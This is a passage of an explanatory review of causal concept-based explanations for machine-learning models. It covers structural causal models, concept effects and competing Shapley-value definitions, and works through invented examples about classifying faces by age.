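# Attributing model predictions to concepts in the world through the data-generating process

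## How a fact about the world reaches a model's prediction

Concept attribution is a branch of explainable AI, which tries to explain what trained models do. It attributes a prediction to properties of the world that people have words for, such as a person's age or illness, although the model receives only pixels, words or columns of numbers. Causal versions treat the model's input as the product of a process that began in the world, and estimate how the prediction would change if something near the start of that process were different.

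Suppose a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into young and old labels a photograph of a man "young". Its input is a grid of pixel values, so one possible explanation is an input attribution, a list of scores for how much each pixel contributed to the result. But a person checking the classifier probably wants to know whether the result depended on the man's age, his hair colour or his not wearing glasses, and none of these is a pixel. Relating the pixels to these properties requires looking at how the picture was produced.

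### From noise to prediction

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) divides the route from the world to a prediction into three parts. For a photograph of a man, the route starts with facts that hold before the photograph is taken, such as his age, his hair colour and whether he wears glasses. These facts are the concepts, written z, and some of them affect others. Age, for example, makes grey hair more likely. Anything else that determines a concept, such as genes or hair dye, goes into a noise term, and the noise terms together are written u. A causal model M maps the noise to concept values.

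Then comes the picture. The concepts help to produce it, and so does everything about the scene that is not on the list of concepts, such as the background, the lighting and the angle of the head. These are the residual factors, w. The function that produces an input x from concepts and residual factors is the concept-to-input map, α. Last, the explained model h takes the picture and returns the prediction ŷ. In symbols:

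z = M(u),  x = α(z, w),  ŷ = h(x)

All the chance in this chain sits in u and w. Once they have values, the rest follows, and the joint probability of everything in the chain factorises accordingly:

p(u, w, z, x, ŷ) = p(u) · p(w) · p(z | u) · I[α(z, w) = x] · I[h(x) = ŷ]

where I[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The separate factor p(w) carries an assumption: the residual factors are independent of the concepts. Suppose that age is on the list and wrinkles are not, so that wrinkles end up in w. Making the man old while holding w fixed would then yield an old man with a young man's skin, and the classifier's response to that picture would be a poor guide to its response to old men.

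Some of the three parts are known much better than others. The explained model, h, is a program that can be run on any picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show this in their diagram with a thick arrow from image to output. They draw thin arrows from the concepts to the image because that process can be very complicated. For a face, α covers skin, light, lens and sensor together, and nobody has written it down. M consists of claims about people, such as how hair changes with age. An explanation of h therefore depends on two further models, α and M, and an error in either can be mistaken for a fact about h.

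To explain an existing photograph, Bjøru and colleagues also need to run α backwards, recovering z and w from x. The causal direction is still from the world to the picture. They intervene only on concepts, because changing pixels directly would cut the link to the concepts, and changes to u or w would have no meaning a person could interpret.

### Prediction and outcome

The outcome y is the man's actual age, and the prediction ŷ is what the classifier h returns. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "age". Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of the paper, *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, separate them with a classifier that returns the same answer for every picture, so ŷ stays constant while people's ages vary. Even if a classifier were perfect and ŷ always equaled y, they would still be different variables, because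 y is upstream of the photograph and ŷ is downstream. Retouching the photograph to make the man look seventy can therefore change the prediction but not his age.

Goyal and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 guides the hand that produces the image, so the label causes the input. The same can happen in medical text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's clinical notes. The physician's actual diagnosis and the hospital's house style both shape the notes, which then determine the prediction ŷ. If the classifier has learned to use a hospital's boilerplate, the hospital is a cause of ŷ, even if it has nothing to do with the patient's illness.

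Bjøru and colleagues write only that it is "rarely meaningful" to treat the input as a cause of the outcome, because there are exceptions. In another example from Feder and colleagues, attributes of a post on an online forum affect how many likes it gets, so the input to a model that predicts likes from the text does cause the outcome. But a prediction can't affect the world that the photograph recorded. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) learn a causal graph from data on image features and predictions. They impose this constraint from the start, allowing the content of an image to cause ŷ and ruling out the reverse.

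The concepts in z can include y itself. For example, true age can be in z alongside hair and glasses, and we can then sensibly ask whether the classifier h would have called a man old if he had been old.

### Seeing and doing

M is based on the structural causal model, which Judea Pearl developed. It has a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from its causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. The functions are deterministic, so two men of the same age can differ in hair colour only because their noise differs. The framework of Bjøru and colleagues also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, which means that no hidden common cause links two concepts on the list.

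A causal graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable in its function, and it normally contains no loops. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, explain these graphs with Pearl's example of a wet floor. The season affects the chance of rain. It also affects whether the neighbours' sprinkler runs, because they program it only for the dry seasons. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the floor, which makes it slippery.

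Suppose somebody sees that the sprinkler is off. This is evidence about the season, so it raises the probability of rain. If they switch the sprinkler off themselves, the fact that it is off is not evidence about the season or the rain. Switching it off is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off), which replaces the sprinkler's function with a fixed value, deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and leaves every other function unchanged. The intervention still affects the floor, which is downstream of the sprinkler, but not the weather.

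### What would have happened to this man

An intervention by itself concerns a population, while a counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular case if a variable had been different and the noise had stayed the same. Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the noise from what actually happened, changing the variable, and recomputing everything downstream of it.

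Two variables are enough to show it. For a study of celebrity photographs, Bjøru and colleagues specified how grey hair depends on age and gender. If one looks only at men, their figures reduce to three kinds of noise:

| Kind of man | Probability | Hair if young | Hair if old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes grey | 0.774 | not grey | not grey |
| Goes grey with age | 0.222 | not grey | grey |
| Grey at any age | 0.004 | grey | grey |

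Grey hair is rare among these celebrities, so the table does not represent men in general. Under the intervention do(old), a man has grey hair with probability 0.222 + 0.004 = 0.226. Under do(young), the probability is 0.004.

For a young man whose hair is not grey, the first step rules out the bottom row, since a man of that kind would already be grey. Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.996, gives 0.777 and 0.223. The second step sets his age to old. The third runs the hair function again with the updated noise, and he turns out grey with probability 0.223. This is close to 0.226, so the first step changes the result little for him.

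A young man who is already grey fits only the bottom row, so he would certainly have been grey had he been old. The intervention on its own still gives 0.226, because it describes a man drawn at random and does not use what this man's photograph shows about which kind he is.

Parafita and Vitrià deliberately skip the first step. They intervene, then draw new values for every concept downstream of the change and keep the rest as they were. The noise in their models is only a way to sample from a distribution, and they show that different ways of sampling from the same distribution would bias the counterfactual in different directions. This is a reasonable worry, but without the first step, their procedure would give the grey-haired young man in the table above dark hair in most of the samples where he is old.

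In explainable AI, "counterfactual" also often means an input similar to the original for which the model gives a different prediction. Bjøru and colleagues call this kind "contrastive" to distinguish it from a causal counterfactual. To find a contrastive counterfactual, one chooses the desired prediction and searches for a change that produces it, whereas for a causal counterfactual one chooses a change in the world and works out what the model would then predict.

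### The size of a concept's effect

With these pieces one can say what it means for a concept to matter to a model. The average concept effect of changing concept C from c to c' is

E[h(X) | do(C = c')] − E[h(X) | do(C = c)]

that is, the mean output when everyone's C is set to c', less the mean output when everyone's C is set to c. Goyal and colleagues introduced it under the name causal concept effect, for concepts that are present or absent, and extended it to concepts with several values by stating which two they compare. Statisticians know the same quantity as the average treatment effect. The concept plays the part of the drug and the model's output that of the patient's recovery.

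In an invented example, h returns a score for "old". Averaged over the residual factors, the score is 0.1 for a young man without grey hair, 0.3 for a young man with it, 0.6 for an old man without it and 0.9 for an old man with it. Half of the men are old, and hair follows the table. Photographs of men with grey hair then score 0.89 on average and those of men without it score 0.32, a gap of 0.57. Most of that gap is due to age, because nearly all the grey-haired men are old. Intervening to make hair grey leaves age unchanged and raises the average score by 0.3 for old men and 0.2 for young men, so the average concept effect of grey hair is 0.25.

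The effect of age depends on whether hair changes with it. If hair follows age, as in M, the mean score is 0.668 under do(old) and 0.101 under do(young), so the total effect, through all causal paths, is 0.57. Goyal and colleagues consider a different contrast, in which one concept changes and all the others keep their values. In this example, that gives a direct effect of 0.51. They note that such a change may be impossible when two concepts are mutually exclusive.

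The individual concept effect is the same comparison for a single case. Write x for the actual input and x' for the input that the same noise and the same residual factors would have produced with C = c'. The effect is then

h(x') − h(x)

If the photograph does not fully determine the noise, we average over the kinds of noise that remain possible. If the invented scores apply to the grey young man, making him old raises his score from 0.3 to 0.9, an effect of 0.6. Drawing his hair afresh would make the effect 0.37. Parafita and Vitrià ask this kind of question about a woman whom a classifier has correctly labelled as a woman, namely how the prediction would have changed if she had had a beard. Averaging the individual differences over the population, each taken from c to c', gives the average effect.

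In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a model, we can run h on both versions of an input, but we still have to construct the counterfactual image x', and how we do so affects the result. Goyal and colleagues include the generating process in their definition as a subscript on the expectation. They distinguish the natural process behind street scenes from a controlled one that pastes a fixed picture of a car into an existing image. The effect of "car" on a bicycle classifier may differ between the two. A concept effect therefore depends on both the model and the process that generates its inputs, so a reported effect is incomplete unless it specifies that process.

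### Where the approach came from

Two papers from 2019 set the pattern. In July Goyal and colleagues defined the average effect and proposed approximating the missing images with a generative model, a network that learns to produce pictures like those in its training data. They left the causal relations among the concepts largely unmodelled. In September Parafita and Vitrià focused on those relations, using an explicit causal graph over the concepts, but they found no existing image generator that met their requirements and tested the method on synthetic shapes. In December 2025 Bjøru and colleagues joined M, α and h in one general framework, which had begun as a scheme for classifying other researchers' methods. It makes no assumptions about the architecture or accuracy of h. The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, from the same Norwegian university, calls explanations of this sort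 "externally causal" because they trace the indirect effect of real-world concepts. It calls methods that trace only the direct effect of the input features "internally causal". *Position* (2026) makes the stronger claim that access to the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering what, how and why questions about a model.

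## What an attribution misses when it stops at the input

People who ask why a model made a prediction may be asking any of three questions. Some want to know what the explained model h does with its input. Others want to know how a fact in the world, such as a person's age, changes the prediction ŷ. Still others hope to learn from the data what affects the outcome y. The answers can differ a great deal, and several disputes about explanation methods are between people answering different questions.

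A small invented model, with rounder figures than the celebrity data, keeps the questions apart. Suppose somebody has read three columns off each photograph: whether the face has wrinkles, whether the hair is grey and whether the person wears reading glasses, each recorded as 1 or 0. The model scores how old the person looks:

h = 0.2 · wrinkles + 0.8 · grey hair

Half the people are old. All the old people have wrinkles and reading glasses, and none of the young people have either. The model ignores the glasses. The probability of grey hair is 0.5 for an old person and 0.1 for a young one. The outcome y is whether the person is old.

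| Question | Age | Wrinkles | Grey hair | Reading glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What weight does h give it? | not an input | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| How much does changing it in the world change ŷ? | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| How much does changing it in the world change y? | age is y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which row someone needs usually depends on what they will do with the answer. A developer about to edit the model needs the weights. An auditor checking whether the model treats old people differently needs the effect of age on ŷ. A doctor who wants to slow ageing needs effects on y. If they relied on either of the other rows, they would spend money on hair dye, which wouldn't help. *Position*, by Amir-Hossein Karimi, sorts questions in a similar way, treating "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world and "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a decision.

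### Where the 0.52 comes from

Making a young person old gives them wrinkles, which adds 0.2 to the score. It also raises their probability of grey hair from 0.1 to 0.5, which adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on average. The total effect of age is therefore 0.52, the difference between a mean score of 0.60 under do(old) and 0.08 under do(young).

The 0.2 and the 0.8 are in the program, but the 0.4 is a fact about people that nobody could find by studying h. Someone who has only the weights, and who treats wrinkles as the sign of age and grey hair as a separate matter, will conclude that age has an effect of 0.2 and miss more than half of its actual effect. If they count both as signs of age, they will add the weights and get 1.0, nearly twice the right figure.

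Reading glasses cause the opposite mistake. People who wear them score 0.60 on average and people who don't score 0.08. This gap of 0.52 is the same as the gap for age, because age and glasses split people into the same two groups. But giving a young man reading glasses doesn't change his score. A method that relies on correlations between features and predictions therefore can't distinguish age, the most important cause in the example, from glasses, which have no effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an explanation made a criminal justice model appear to depend on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

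### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley values are among the most widely studied input attributions. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. When they explain a prediction, the players are the features, and the sum to be divided is the difference between this prediction and the average one. We reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes as each one joins, and average over all possible orders. With d features, feature i gets

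φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and v(S), the value function, is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Shapley proved that this is the only division with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. But the proof assumes that v is given, and a trained model doesn't come with one. The program h needs a number in every column, so somebody has to decide which values to put in the columns treated as unknown.

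Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the two main choices. Interventional values fill the unknown columns from people drawn at random, whatever the known columns contain. Conditional values, also called observational, fill them from people who share the known values:

interventional: v(S) = E[h(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[h(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two functions agree only if the features are independent. Here, "interventional" refers to an intervention on a column of the input, not on a concept in the world.

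An old man with wrinkles, grey hair and reading glasses scores 1.0. The average score is 0.34, which leaves 0.66 to divide among the features. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from its average. Wrinkles get 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10, grey hair gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56, and the glasses get nothing.

With conditional values, learning only that he wears reading glasses reveals that he is old, and the expected score rises from 0.34 to 0.60. Averaged over all the orders, the glasses get 0.09, wrinkles 0.09 and grey hair 0.48. If we drop the glasses column and recompute, wrinkles get 0.15 and grey hair 0.51. The glasses column therefore gets credit that would otherwise go to the columns h uses, even though h never uses the glasses.

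In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues produced the same pattern with a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit and reduced the shares of the other features. The researchers see a possible use for this when a company leaves a sensitive feature out of a model but the model reconstructs it from correlated ones, because conditional values can expose the dependence. They grant that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

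### The case for stopping at the input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional values are the wrong choice. They distinguish a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but we can change the number in one column without changing the others. On this view, the only arrows that matter run from the columns to the output. Intervening on the columns then gives exactly the interventional value function, which we can compute without a causal graph of the world.

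Janzing and colleagues' simplest example has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The conditional Shapley value of the second feature is x₁/2 − 1/4, so when both features are 1 it gets 1/4, although f ignores it. They explain that this doesn't violate Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the rule applies to the game and not to f, and in the conditional game the second feature adds information about the first.

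SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular, defined its scores with conditional expectations but approximated these with interventional expectations, which were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional expectations were the correct choice, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation were making it worse.

This is a convincing account of what h does with its input, and the paper explicitly excludes causal relations outside the computer. Setting the wrinkles column to 1 and leaving the hair column alone is a good test of a program, but when people grow old, their hair usually changes too.

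Chen and colleagues accept both kinds of Shapley value and argue that the choice depends on the application. To test the case where explanations should be true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the LendingClub site. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the other. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional ranking puts first the feature that changes the output most when set to its average, and the test measured that same change.

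Applicants also need to know how a fact in the world affects ŷ, and they probably aren't asking about columns. They can act only on their lives, where changing one thing changes others. *Position* gives the example of a rejected applicant who is told to get more education. Following the advice would also make them older and probably change their salary, and both age and salary may be inputs to the model.

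To study a case where explanations should be true to the data, Chen and colleagues took gene activity from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional values than with interventional values, because conditional values spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. But they got a similar benefit by keeping interventional values and switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Spreading credit is useful only for drawing up a shortlist, because a gene that merely accompanies a causal gene also gets a share, as the reading glasses did.

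### Many pixels and no names

So far every column has had a name, but a photograph has perhaps a million pixels, many of which carry the same information. Suppose that wrinkles darken 100 pixels together and that h uses their average. The score of 0.10 for the old man's wrinkles then splits into 100 scores of 0.001, each easy to miss among the rest. If h used just one of those pixels, that pixel would get the whole 0.10, even though both versions of h would agree on every real photograph.

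Conditional values also split credit, but according to correlations in the data. Chen and colleagues simulated the function x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point where all three features equal 1. With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. When x₂ and x₃ are correlated, their scores move towards each other, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

Another problem with interventional scores is that they depend on inputs that could never occur. If we hold the old man's wrinkles fixed and draw the other columns at random, half of the resulting rows describe a wrinkled person without reading glasses, and no such person exists in the population. This doesn't cause trouble for a linear model that ignores glasses, but a neural network's output may be arbitrary for a kind of face that was absent from its training data.

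Sarpong and Commey take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1) and suppose that the two features are always equal in the data. With (0, 0) as the point of comparison, each feature gets ½, but computing this requires running f on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. We can add that the functions x₁ · x₂, x₁ and x₂ all return the same number wherever x₁ and x₂ are equal and each is 0 or 1, yet their attributions at (1, 1) are (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These differences matter to someone worried about tampered inputs but are irrelevant to someone asking about people and their ages.

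Even a correct account of h can confuse its reader. Suppose a camera flash brightens hair, and h corrects for this by subtracting the brightness of the wall behind the person. The wall's pixels then get large scores, although the wall has nothing to do with anyone's age. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age only to remove age-related variation from other features. Age looks important in the explanation, although it has no relationship with default in their example.

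Finally, highlighting a region of pixels doesn't identify the concept the model used. If the highest scores cover a man's hair, the model may be responding to its colour, its length or a receding hairline, and the scores don't distinguish between these. Afroogh and colleagues give a medical example. When a radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and is deciding whether to order a biopsy, a good heat map only highlights the lesion they have already found. A later section compares heat maps with concept-level methods on faces.

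### Letting credit travel upstream

Causal inference methods don't solve these problems by themselves. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) estimate the average effect of each input feature on the model's output, using the weighting methods that statisticians use when they can't run a trial. The analysis is causal, but it starts at the input, so it includes age only if age is an input feature. The methods also require that each value of a feature can occur with any values of the others. That requirement fails here because nobody has wrinkles without reading glasses, so a sample of real people can't separate the effects of the two. Running h on one edited row would separate them.

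Other researchers have changed the value function so that causes can collect credit for their effects. Tom Heskes and three colleagues proposed one such change in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). When a feature becomes known, their method sets it by intervention and lets the features downstream of it respond, according to a causal graph over the features:

v(S) = E[h(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Adding a column for age to the example, with zero weight in h, shows what difference this makes. The table shows four ways to divide the old man's 0.66. The last row uses asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier variant that includes only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

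| Shapley values | Age | Wrinkles | Grey hair | Reading glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Causal | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.26 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values assign some credit to age and none to the glasses, which improves on both rows above. The asymmetric value for age, 0.26, is half the total effect, as it should be when the comparison is with an average population where half the people are already old.

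Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. Causal Shapley values can intervene on an effect before its cause is known. In the example, wrinkles get 0.05 because they join before age in half of the orders, and the method then scores a population in which young people have wrinkles too. Asymmetric values avoid this by always adding a cause before its effects, but the cause then gets no credit for its interactions with them. This makes no difference here, because h only adds, but it would matter in a model that multiplied age by grey hair.

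Their own method, DAG-SHAP, assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features. It changes the value that one cause passes to one effect and keeps every other arrow fixed, so it can separate a feature's direct influence on the output from its influence through other features. The researchers set four requirements: scores must reflect interventions and not correlations, they must add up, a feature must be able to receive credit in combination with its effects, and it must receive credit only for the part of its value that does not come from its causes. By the last requirement, wrinkles should get no credit, since age fully determines them in this population. Sun and colleagues show that, among the methods they consider, only DAG-SHAP meets all four requirements. Someone who does not accept these requirements would have less reason to prefer it.

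All of these methods need a causal graph over the observed features, which makes them much less useful for photographs. Pixels vary together because age, hair and lighting produced them, not because one pixel causes another, and those causes are not in the input. With no arrows between the features, setting one doesn't change the others, and causal Shapley values reduce to interventional ones. To credit age for its effect on a picture, somebody has to add age to the causal model and specify how it alters the picture.

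### When the question is about the outcome

Methods that estimate the effect of a feature on y form a different family, although they also give one score for each feature. A recent example is *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026), which takes a table of features and outcomes and estimates, for each feature, how much the average outcome would change if somebody moved that feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

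The researchers trained a neural network on synthetic tables, each generated by a randomly drawn structural causal model. Because they had the causal model, they could compute the true effects and train the network to predict them from the table alone. They tested the network on small causal structures and compared its predictions with SHAP scores for a conventional predictor of y. The two kinds of score are in different units, so they are best compared within each column.

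| Causal structure | Feature | True effect on y | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes y | X | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Z causes X and y | X | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X₁ causes X₂, which causes y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| X₁ causes X₂, which causes y | X₂ | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| y causes X | X | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| X and y both cause C | C | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives X₁ in the chain almost no credit, because X₁ adds nothing to a prediction that already uses X₂. An attribution that stops at wrinkles and grey hair misses age for the same reason. SHAP also gives high scores to consequences of y, which help predict y but can't change it. FADO correctly gives zero to variables that have no effect on y, but it underestimates the real effects, in some cases by half.

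FADO did worse on a real experiment in which a shop sent promotional e-mails to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a decoy column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing the decoy could not make anyone visit the site, but FADO estimated its effect as 1.03 and the e-mail's as −0.01. FADO had handled this "y causes X" structure perfectly in the synthetic tests. Across 124 other randomised trials, its estimates correlated at 0.85 with the measured treatment effects, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task.

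Even a flawless FADO would not help the auditor, because the procedure does not use h. FADO's output would be the same for a model that puts all its weight on reading glasses as for the model in the example. Wrinkles, grey hair and glasses are all consequences of y in the example, so the correct answer for each is zero, however the classifier uses them.

Flaxman and colleagues also tested causal Shapley values against true effects on y. Even with the correct causal model, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.77. Do-Shapley, a related method that attributes effects on the outcome itself, reached 0.94 to 0.98 with the same information. Causal Shapley values probably did worse because they divide up individual predictions rather than effects on the outcome. The researchers also point out that interventional Shapley values match the effects of real interventions only if no feature causes another.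 Janzing and colleagues could agree, since they were intervening on input columns.

### Does an explanation need the true causal model?

*Position* uses two theorems to argue that explaining a model requires the true causal model of the world. Karimi reduces the purposes of explainable AI to six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how the model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed for another input. An answer is "accurate and complete" if it equals the answer from the true structural causal model.

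Two theorems state that the true model is sufficient and necessary for answering all six questions correctly. Sufficiency follows almost directly from the definition of a structural causal model, whose functions and noise distribution fix every probability, intervention and counterfactual among its variables. Necessity means that any rival model that differs from the true one in even one function, or in the noise distribution, gives at least one wrong answer.

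The proof of necessity assumes that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that for any two different causal models M and M̂ in the class under consideration, there is a question Q among the six with Q(M) ≠ Q(M̂). This assumption leaves little to prove, because a different model then gives a different answer to at least one question, and that answer is wrong by definition.

The assumption can also fail. Karimi defends it for pairs of models that fit the same data but have an arrow pointing in opposite directions, which we can tell apart by intervening. But two models can have the same arrows and different functions. Let u be a noise term spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that an old person has grey hair when u is below 0.5 and a young person when u is below 0.1. In a second model, old people have grey hair when u is above 0.5 and young people when it is above 0.9.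 The functions differ, but both models give the same probabilities, effects of interventions and counterfactuals for age, hair and ŷ. The assumption holds only if we exclude such pairs or count them as a single model.

The theorem also concerns answering all six questions exactly right, and hardly anyone asks all six. If a causal model wrongly implied that only four in five old people have reading glasses, its estimate of the effect of age on ŷ would still be 0.52. For questions about how h works, the relevant causal model is h itself, as Karimi accepts, and anyone with the program already has that model.

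Karimi anticipates some of this. He describes the theorems as a normative ideal and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor, which researchers approximate but never have. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because we can test a classifier's predictions on new data, but we usually have no record of how a man's photograph would have looked had he been older.

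He also concedes that he is exchanging one hard problem for another, but argues that researchers should face the hard problem openly instead of producing more methods that nobody can check. He adds that even a partial causal model is useful, because a change in circumstances usually changes only one mechanism. In the example, if hair dye became popular and only 20% of old people had visible grey hair, the weights of h would stay the same, and we could recompute the effect of age as 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If we had only the correlation between age and ŷ, we would have to start again.

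In his last reply, he concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for finding patterns or biases, and that the amount of causal knowledge required depends on what the person wants to do. This is much weaker than saying that the true model is necessary, and more plausible. Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim reached a related conclusion in May 2026, which also requires less than the true model. According to Flaxman and colleagues, the three proved that no method can meet all of their requirements for an explanation without some causal assumptions.

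Afroogh and colleagues, including Karimi, are less hopeful about explaining complex models after the fact. They argue that explainable AI by default "explains the model, not the world", while its promoters sell it to doctors and banks, who will naturally assume it explains patients and borrowers. They don't expect causal methods to fix this. These methods clarify what would count as an explanation, but they depend on assumptions about hidden common causes and measurement that are hard to satisfy for deep networks. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a system's outputs, much as doctors relied on trials of paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works.

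Verification of this kind can establish how often a model is right, but it doesn't answer all of the auditor's questions. In the example, a young person with grey hair scores 0.8 and an old person without it scores 0.2. Experts who checked the scores against people's real ages would soon find these errors. They would still have to ask what the score would have been with different hair to learn that hair colour was responsible, and how much of the gap in scores between old and young people passes through it.

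## Choosing the concepts and drawing their causal graph

To estimate a concept effect, researchers first have to decide which concepts to include and which of them affect which others. Software can help, but data alone can't determine either choice, because a dataset contains only the concepts someone recorded, and several causal graphs usually fit the same data.

### What belongs on the list

Bjøru and colleagues set three requirements for the list of concepts. Changing the concepts should be able to move an input across the model's decision boundary. The concepts should be independent of the residual factors. The choice of concepts should not depend on what the model ought to use.

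The model from the previous section, h = 0.2 · wrinkles + 0.8 · grey hair, shows why it matters which concepts we list. Suppose it labels a face "old" if the score is above 0.5. The only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, so adding or removing wrinkles never changes the label, while adding or removing grey hair always does. If wrinkles were the only concept on the list, we would conclude that nothing about a person affects the label.

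A list of what a model ought to use is quick for experts to write, but it can omit things the model does use. A dermatologist's list of the signs of skin cancer wouldn't include pen marks, yet Sani and colleagues recount a case in which violet markings on the images changed how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

Bjøru and colleagues nearly broke their own rule when choosing among the 40 attributes labelled in their celebrity photographs. They kept the ones that correlated most with the target (being young, for example), which favours signs of a person's real age over anything the classifier picked up by mistake. Correlation with the prediction ŷ would have been a better first filter. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) started from the model instead. It highlighted the image regions that most affected a classifier's output, and 58 crowd workers named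 the objects, colours and shapes in them. This method can find unexpected concepts, but only if a worker thinks to name them.

A long list of concepts is more likely to be independent of the residual factors, because any unlisted concept that correlates with a listed one violates that independence. But with a long list, many combinations of values become rare or never occur, and there are more arrows to get wrong. Sani and colleagues merged the 312 attributes that came with their bird photographs into 26. They also assume that no concept exactly determines another, which is false in the invented population because wrinkles and reading glasses always occur together.

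### Credit for an omitted concept

Suppose we list wrinkles but forget grey hair. People with wrinkles score 0.60 on average and people without them score 0.08, so wrinkles appear to have an effect of 0.52, although their true effect is 0.2. The other 0.32 belongs to grey hair, which is more common among people with wrinkles because age causes both. In general, if h = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ and c₂ is missing from the list, a regression on c₁ alone gives it the weight

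β₁ + β₂ · δ

where δ is the average difference in c₂ between cases with c₁ and cases without it. Here that is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4. The false credit disappears only if the omitted concept has no effect on the model or no correlation with the listed one.

Age would also get 0.52 if it were the only concept on the list, but that attribution would be correct, because aging turns hair grey. The problem arises when the omitted concept accompanies the listed one without being caused by it.

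A list that omits a concept can still predict the model's output accurately. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) requires a "complete" list, one whose concepts fully account for the model's output, and measures completeness by how accurately the concepts alone predict that output. In the invented population, 0.2 · reading glasses + 0.8 · grey hair predicts every score exactly. A list of glasses and grey hair would therefore pass, although the glasses have no effect and only stand in for the missing wrinkles.

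Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct for concepts that nobody labelled. They assume that the model's output is a weighted sum of all the relevant concepts, listed or not. They use a language model to turn each input text into a vector of numbers, and then subtract everything in the vectors that a linear function of the listed concepts can predict. The remainder supplies "pseudo-concepts":

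C_pseudo = (I − P)H

where H holds the text vectors, I is the identity matrix and P projects onto the listed concepts. Finally, they fit a linear model to the listed concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

They tested the method on restaurant reviews with labels for food, service, noise and ambiance. Human editors had rewritten reviews to change one of these aspects, so Gao and Chen could compare each estimated effect with the real change in a sentiment classifier's output. When two of the four concepts were hidden, the method's average error for a classifier built on the language model BERT was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a regression on the other two concepts. With one concept hidden, the errors were 0.99 and 1.10. Classifiers built on two other language models showed the same pattern. Another method, which trains on pairs of original and edited reviews, did about as well, but few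 datasets contain such pairs.

These gains probably don't come from removing false credit. In a least-squares regression, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their weights unchanged. With wrinkles listed and grey hair missing, the ideal pseudo-concept is a person's grey hair (1 or 0) minus the average for people with the same skin. The fitted model is then

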